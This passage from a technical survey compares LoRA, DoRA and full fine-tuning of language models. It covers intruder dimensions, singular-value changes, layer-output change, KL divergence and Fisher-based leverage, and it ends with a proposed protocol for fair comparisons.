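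Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning it could move the point of collapse. They also note that Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 in a different set-up without a collapse, which shows that high rank alone is not enough to make LoRA fail.

Full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over the same three seeds and DoRA averaged 74.4%, so full fine-tuning was not clearly better here. DoRA scored higher with the first seed and slightly lower with the other two. On logic puzzles, the scores followed the order that the capacity theory predicts: 11.8% for LoRA, 16.6% for DoRA and 19.1% for full fine-tuning, with one seed each.

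However, full fine-tuning did worst on a test of unfamiliar problems. After training on the hard mathematics problems, the models were tested on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Full fine-tuning scored 1.35%, LoRA 9.95% and DoRA 11.04%, so resembling full fine-tuning would have been a disadvantage on this test.

It is also unclear whether DoRA resembled full fine-tuning in this experiment. Kazakov and Javat calculated each update's effective rank, the exponential of the singular-value entropy that Chang and colleagues used. DoRA's updates had a considerably higher effective rank than full fine-tuning's, whereas Chang and colleagues had found DoRA's entropy slightly lower than full fine-tuning's on language-understanding tasks. The method closest to full fine-tuning may therefore depend on the task as well as the measurement.

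### What accuracy can show about the slope

Two methods can reach similar accuracy while changing the weights differently. On VL-BART, DoRA and full fine-tuning scored within 0.1 points of each other, but DoRA rotated the weight columns much further than full fine-tuning did. The tuning studies therefore do not show whether LoRA and DoRA change weights differently, only that any such difference had little effect on the best scores.

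A higher benchmark score also doesn't confirm that the slope measures capacity. DoRA could beat LoRA because its learning rate suited it better, because its extra scaling factors help, or because its answers are easier for the scoring code to parse. Any of these would raise DoRA's score, whatever the sign of the slope.

Varying the amount of training data comes closer to testing capacity. If one method could store more than another, its lead should grow with more data. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at rank 128 on between 5,000 and 395,000 mathematics examples, and LoRA and its variants improved at almost the same rate. Rank 128 may provide more capacity than the largest of these datasets needs, so the same test at rank 4 or 8 would be more demanding.

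No published study appears to relate the slope to accuracy across runs. Comparisons such as the one for BiDoRA give one slope per method for each type of matrix, and the methods differ in many other ways. A proper test would calculate the slope and the score for many runs of a single method. If the slope measures capacity, runs with more negative slopes should fit the training data better and, unless they overfit, score higher, even among runs with the same learning rate and similar Delta D. Learning-rate searches already produce dozens of suitable runs, so researchers would only need to save the weights at a few checkpoints in each.

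## What would a comparison without the decomposition look like?

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a comparison of fine-tuning methods should give the same answer for all of them. Column lengths and cosines don't, and neither do most other measures that use only the weights. The alternative is to run the networks and compare what they compute, but this requires choosing data and makes it harder to tell which weights are responsible for a difference.

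### Which measures depend on how the network is written?

The table below extends the earlier comparison of lengths and singular values to other measures. As before, the pretrained and fine-tuned networks are rewritten in the same way, and sizes are relative to the pretrained matrix. "Outputs only" means the measure stays the same if the rewriting acts on the matrix's outputs, but not if it acts on the inputs. "Inputs only" means the reverse.

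| Measure | Rotation | One scale per matrix | One scale per channel | Any rewriting that preserves the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column lengths and cosines | Outputs only | Same | Inputs only | Changes |
| Whole-matrix length and cosine | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Singular values of the update | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Angles between old and new singular vectors | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
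| Relative change in a layer's outputs on real inputs | Same | Same | Inputs only | Changes |
| Divergence between output distributions | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Only the divergence between output distributions passes every test, and it passes by definition, because a rewriting that preserves the network's function also preserves its output probabilities.

Comparing a single layer's outputs nearly works, but the result still depends on how the output channels are scaled. The earlier matrix with columns (3, 4) and (0, 2) turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 4). Adding (1, −1) to the first column changes that output by 28% of its length. Tripling the first output channel, and dividing by three in the next matrix to compensate, raises the figure to 32%, while tripling the second channel instead lowers it to 26%. For query matrices, comparing attention scores (the products of queries and keys)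 avoids this problem because the scaling factors cancel.

The other measures are still useful for comparing methods that start from the same pretrained weights, because they describe how training changed those weights. The best-known example uses singular vectors.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for structural differences between models that had learned a task about equally well. They mention Liu and colleagues' finding, but note that LoRA may have changed magnitude and direction differently only because it fitted the task less well.

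Each singular value of a matrix has a left singular vector, the direction in the output along which that stretch acts. Shuttleworth and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Compute the singular vectors of the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices.
2. Take the ten fine-tuned vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Find each one's highest cosine, ignoring sign, with any pretrained singular vector.
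4. Count the vector as an "intruder dimension" if that cosine is below a chosen threshold.
5. Add up the counts over all matrices in the model.

The pretrained vectors of a 768 by 768 matrix already span every direction, so any intruder is a combination of them. A vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 0.036 with each. An intruder is an even mixture of many pretrained vectors that has become one of the matrix's most important axes.

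LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16, and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top ten vectors, even with a lenient threshold. LoRA on mathematics also had none at rank 2,048. The one exception to the contrast was on code, where the two methods looked very similar when the count covered more of each matrix's singular vectors.

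The RoBERTa settings make it hard to attribute this to low rank alone, because LoRA's learning rate fell as rank rose. Shuttleworth and colleagues set alpha to twice the rank and kept alpha times the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate was 0.0012 at rank 1 and about 0.000019 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning used 0.00001. LoRA's rate was therefore 120 times that of full fine-tuning at rank 1 and less than twice that at rank 64, where intruders nearly disappeared.

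Other results also point to the course of training:

- With alpha fixed at 8, every rank of LoRA produced intruders, including rank 64.
- At rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders, although test accuracy ended up similar.
- Freezing A, with all its singular values equal, and training only B sharply reduced their number.

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 768, which can produce any update to a 768 by 768 matrix. They measured the effective rank of the updates, defined as the exponential of the singular-value entropy. It was above 400 for full fine-tuning, above 100 for rank-768 LoRA with alpha at twice the rank, and below 50 with alpha at 8. Limits on what LoRA can represent can't explain these differences, because it has none at that rank.

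Shuttleworth and colleagues anticipated the objection that their hyperparameters caused the intruders. They replied that they had used settings from earlier papers and common software, and had also examined models trained by others. This answers a charge of selective reporting well and shows that intruders are common in practice, but it doesn't separate the effect of low rank from that of the learning rate.

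### How strong must an update be?

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated a threshold for the largest singular value of the update, above which an intruder should appear. The threshold depends only on the singular values of the pretrained matrix. To test it, they scaled the updates in 18 adapters up and down and recorded where intruders first appeared.

The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Assigning each adapter's median threshold to all its matrices did about as well, at 83%, but that method requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't distinguish between an adapter's matrices. The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without fairly well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked about equally well in a second set of runs that varied the rank, learning rate and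 parametrization, including DoRA.

With the same training recipe at rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2-7B to 91% in Mistral-7B. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced that share from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. A share that varies this much with the learning rate and the base model can't be a fixed property of LoRA.

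Full fine-tuning was much further from the threshold. Its updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% and 0.8% of the required strength. Two LoRA adapters for the same models reached about 26% and 57% of their measured thresholds, 50 to 70 times the percentages for full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar attribute this contrast to the spreading, but spreading can explain only part of it. At equal total size, an update spread over 385 directions has a largest singular value at most about 20 times smaller than one concentrated in a single direction. The full fine-tuning updates were probably also smaller, or more closely aligned with existing directions.

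The intruders seem to affect how much a model forgets. In the RoBERTa learning-rate sweep, their number had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text. A higher learning rate could raise both, so Shuttleworth and colleagues also weakened the intruders directly. Reducing the top intruder in each matrix of a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, weakening neighbouring pretrained vectors instead of the intruders made forgetting worse.

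Xie and Alanwar ran another test that is relevant to any measure of size. They strengthened either the Mistral matrices above the threshold or those below it, adding the same total amount of weight change each time. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in one case and to 39 in the other. On Qwen and Llama the two effects differed only by a factor of about 1.5, but in all three models the same amount of weight change did more damage in one set of matrices than in the other.

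Any count of intruders requires choosing a cosine threshold, how many top vectors to examine, and whether to use input-side or output-side vectors. Xie and Alanwar's main criteria held for cosine thresholds from 0.25 to 0.70. *VeFA* (2025) found that a layer can have a moderate number of intruders that carry a large share of the update, or the reverse, so layers can rank differently by intruder count than by intruder strength.

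### Do changes in singular values matter for the task?

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tested this by undoing the changes. They compared LoRA, DoRA and four other methods, tuning the learning rate for each method and using three random seeds. They did not include full fine-tuning.

For both LoRA and DoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, the change in singular values was only 3% to 4% as large as the whole weight change. Small random updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give a ratio of about 1.6%. Li and colleagues then restored the pretrained singular values while keeping the new singular vectors, and the models largely kept their task performance.

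If magnitude means singular values, LoRA and DoRA both learned these tasks almost entirely by changing direction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that DoRA does better because it controls magnitude better, although column lengths can change while singular values stay the same.

### Change in a layer's outputs

Let X hold the inputs that reach a layer when the pretrained network processes some sample text, with one column per position. If W' is the fine-tuned matrix, the relative change in the layer's outputs is

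||(W' − W0)X|| / ||W0X||

where the norms are Frobenius norms. This takes one run of the pretrained network to record X, followed by two matrix multiplications per layer.

The result depends on the inputs. In the 2 by 2 example, adding (1, −1) to the first column changes the output by 28% for the input (1, 0), by about 6% for (0.1, 1), and not at all for (0, 1). A large change to a column has little effect on the output if the input it multiplies is usually close to zero. Neither Delta M nor Delta D reflects this.

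The formula uses the pretrained inputs for both matrices, so it isolates the effect of one matrix. When the whole fine-tuned network runs, the layer's inputs have changed too. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) writes the total change after a layer as the change carried over from earlier layers plus the change the layer itself creates. Because later layers can amplify or cancel earlier changes, the difference in total change between two neighbouring layers is not the second layer's own contribution.

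Published comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning mostly measure the total change:

- *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) measured how widely an image-text model spreads its attention. On pet photographs at a learning rate of 0.00005, the entropy of the attention in layer 12 fell by 20.3% under full fine-tuning and by 11.5% under LoRA. On satellite images, LoRA broadened the attention at every learning rate.
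- *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same examples relative to each other. In layers 9 to 11, full fine-tuning moved further from the pretrained arrangement than LoRA did.
- *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare full fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. In one model family the similarity stayed close to 1 through most layers, but in others the two methods diverged at different depths.

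Attention entropy has the advantage of not changing when queries are rescaled against keys. However, the CLIP comparison used the same nominal learning rate for both methods, which doesn't treat them equally, as we saw from the arithmetic for LoRA's first step. This may explain part of the gap between 20.3% and 11.5%.

### Divergence from the base model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If the base model gives a token probability p and the fine-tuned model gives it q, the divergence is

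KL = sum over tokens of p log(p/q)

averaged over positions in a text. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the base model gives two tokens 50% each and fine-tuning changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22. With the models in the opposite order it is 0.19, so a study has to state which order it uses.

The comparison requires running each model once over the text. The choice of text matters more than the compute, because a large divergence may be what training was meant to achieve if the text contains examples of the new task, but is usually a side effect if the text is unrelated.

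In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined which measures predict forgetting. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods in a small image classifier, and 71% in language models. The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not predict forgetting consistently.

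*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52, meaning that a straight-line fit explains 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, and noise in that estimate would weaken the correlation. KL divergence directly measures how much a model's predictions have changed, but it isn't a reliable substitute for testing what the model has forgotten.

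Several studies from 2026 compare how LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's behaviour at different learning rates. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), Qwen2.5 learned to answer in German. When behaviour was plotted against learning rate, full fine-tuning followed the same curve as LoRA, but at learning rates about eight times lower. This is one task on one model, but it shows that a difference between the methods at a single learning rate can be a difference in how far each has trained.

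*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested each method over its own range of learning rates and measured the loss on held-out text. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. The recommended rates were 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33, so the usual factor of ten is only a starting point.

The evidence on forgetting is more divided. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA generally forgets less than full fine-tuning even at equal accuracy, except at high learning rates. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced LoRA's advantage when each method used only the learning rate at which it learned best. When full fine-tuning could also use lower rates, at least one fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference between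 LoRA and DoRA. DoRA usually scored higher on the task, but its loss on Wikipedia text typically rose somewhat more.

### Weighting an update by its effect

KL divergence also leads to a measure of update size that takes the network's function into account. Let Δ be the list of changes to all the weights. For a small update,

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the output probabilities respond to each weight, and its other entries record whether changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other. Ordinary length counts every weight equally, whereas this formula counts them by their effect on the outputs.

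We can compute Δᵀ F Δ without storing F, which is far too large to store because a model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion rows and columns. A single pass through the network can calculate how the update changes each logit, the score the network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Δᵀ F Δ is the variance of those changes under the base model's probabilities, averaged over positions.

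Suppose two tokens each have probability 50%, and an update raises the first logit by 0.2. The variance of the logit changes is 0.01, and the predicted divergence is half of that, 0.005. If the update raises both logits by 0.2, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. If the first token has a probability of 99%, raising just its logit by 0.2 gives a predicted divergence of about 0.0002.

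Like the full divergence, the Fisher formula depends on the text. It is accurate only for small updates, and for such updates its value is the same under every rescaling or rotation that preserves the function.

### Leverage

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, used the Fisher formula to define "leverage", which compares an update's effect with that of random updates of the same size:

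leverage = Δᵀ F Δ / average of Rᵀ F R

where R is a random update with the same length as Δ, applied to the same starting model. A leverage of 1 means that the update changes the outputs no more than a random one would.

If two weights affect the outputs in nearly the same way, F might have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Random updates of the same length as (1, 1) give an average of 2. The update (1, 1) gives 3.8, a leverage of 1.9, because its two changes reinforce each other. The update (1, −1) has the same length, but its leverage is only 0.1 because its changes nearly cancel.

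Shiromani measured released checkpoints of several open language models. The table gives approximate weight changes as a percentage of the length of all the weights taken as one vector. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training stage | Weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37% to 38% | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
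| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |
| DPO | 0.01% to 0.1% | 378 to 22,570 |

Reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.1%, but the effect was hundreds of times that of a random change of the same size, and over a thousand times in one case. This ratio, the leverage, compares effects measured by KL divergence, which grows with the square of an update's size. A random update would therefore have to be only about 26 times as large to make up for a leverage of 700. An update with high leverage can also have a small total effect. If random updates of the same size have about the same effect on both starting models, the formula gives supervised fine-tuning a total effect nearly 200 times that of reinforcement learning, although the fine-tuning updates are too large for the formula to be exact.

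In controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage also fell steadily as supervised fine-tuning and DPO moved the weights further. At a weight change of about 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of supervised fine-tuning, so much of the far larger gap between the released models reflects how far training moved their weights. Training directly in a 16-bit format, without a more precise copy of the weights, left 36% to 99% of the weights unchanged and lowered leverage by up to a factor of seven.

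Shiromani compared stages of training, but the same calculation could compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. In the reinforcement-learning runs described in *What Broke & Why*, LoRA's updates were a seventh as large as those of full fine-tuning, so they would need 49 times the leverage to change the outputs by the same amount. We would need both the weight change and the leverage to tell whether the two models ended up equally far from the base model.

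The choice of random baseline brings back some dependence on how the network is written. The formula determines how each of the three baselines Shiromani used changes when the network is written differently.

| Random baseline | Rotation | One scale per matrix | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same total length | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Same length in each matrix | Same | Same | Changes |
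| Same individual changes, with random signs | Changes | Same | Same |

No baseline passes every test. For LoRA, the best one is probably the baseline that matches the update's length in each matrix. Randomly rotating BA on both sides preserves its low rank, which random signs would destroy. It also gives the same average as unrestricted random updates of the same length, so the update's low rank gives it no built-in advantage or disadvantage.

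### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is an original proposal. It extends the sweep of learning rate, rank and weight decay described earlier so that it also connects changes in the weights to changes in the network.

1. **Tune each method separately.** Widen the range of learning rates until the best one is no longer at either end, choose it on validation data, and report results on other data.
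2. **Match runs on loss.** Save checkpoints often and compare those with equal validation loss. Repeat the comparison for checkpoints with equal Delta D.
3. **Use at least five seeds per method.** Calculate one correlation across layers for each run, and treat the runs, not the layers or checkpoints, as independent observations.
4. **Log signed changes.** For each layer, record the average parallel and perpendicular parts of the column updates, relative to the original column length. Do the same for rows.
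5. **Add random updates.** Rotate each matrix's real update at random on both sides, which preserves its singular values, and recalculate Delta M and Delta D. Twenty draws would show what trend the update sizes alone produce.
6. **Report the KL divergence from the base model.** Measure it on held-out examples of the task and on a fixed sample of general text.

Published comparisons rarely meet even the basic requirements. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced fine-tuning methods. Only nine clearly documented training both the new method and its main baseline repeatedly and reported the resulting uncertainty. Only seven clearly selected each method's learning rate from at least three values on separate validation data. Repeating training with different seeds matters because the differences between methods are small. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier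 work with 10 to 20 seeds in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

A further experiment would test capacity directly by multiplying each column of a pretrained model's query matrices by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then training the original model to reproduce the altered model's output probabilities. Full fine-tuning and DoRA with one magnitude per column can make this change exactly, but low-rank LoRA generally can't. The KL divergence that remains after LoRA training would show how much the limit on rank matters on real text.

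The original claim would gain support if LoRA's changes in length and direction remained more closely linked than those in the random updates at equal loss and Delta D, and if the link weakened as the rank rose. The link would also have to hurt LoRA's performance. LoRA should leave a clearly larger divergence in the test with rescaled columns, and on ordinary tasks it should fit the training data worse where the link is strongest.

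The claim would be weaker if the random updates reproduced LoRA's trend, or if the sweep showed that the trend's sign was determined by update size or weight decay. It would also be weaker if LoRA and full fine-tuning had opposite trends but reached the same loss and diverged from the base model by similar amounts. The methods would then change the weights differently, but with no visible connection to learning capacity.

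### Where in the weights?

Functional measures show that two models differ but give less information about where. One way to locate the difference is to replace a single matrix in the base model with its fine-tuned version and measure the resulting divergence. However, the effects of separate matrices don't add up to the total effect, because each layer passes its changes on to later ones.

Another approach is to trace circuits, the sets of components and connections that a model uses for a task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that circuits changed in very similar ways under LoRA and full fine-tuning, with connections changing much more than components.

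For some changes, no functional measure can show which matrix changed. Multiplying a query matrix and its bias by 1.1 multiplies every attention score by 1.1, if the model doesn't normalize its queries or keys. Multiplying the key matrix and its bias by 1.1 has the same effect. The two updated networks give identical outputs for every input, so comparing their outputs can't show which of the two matrices changed, only that the query-key pair did.
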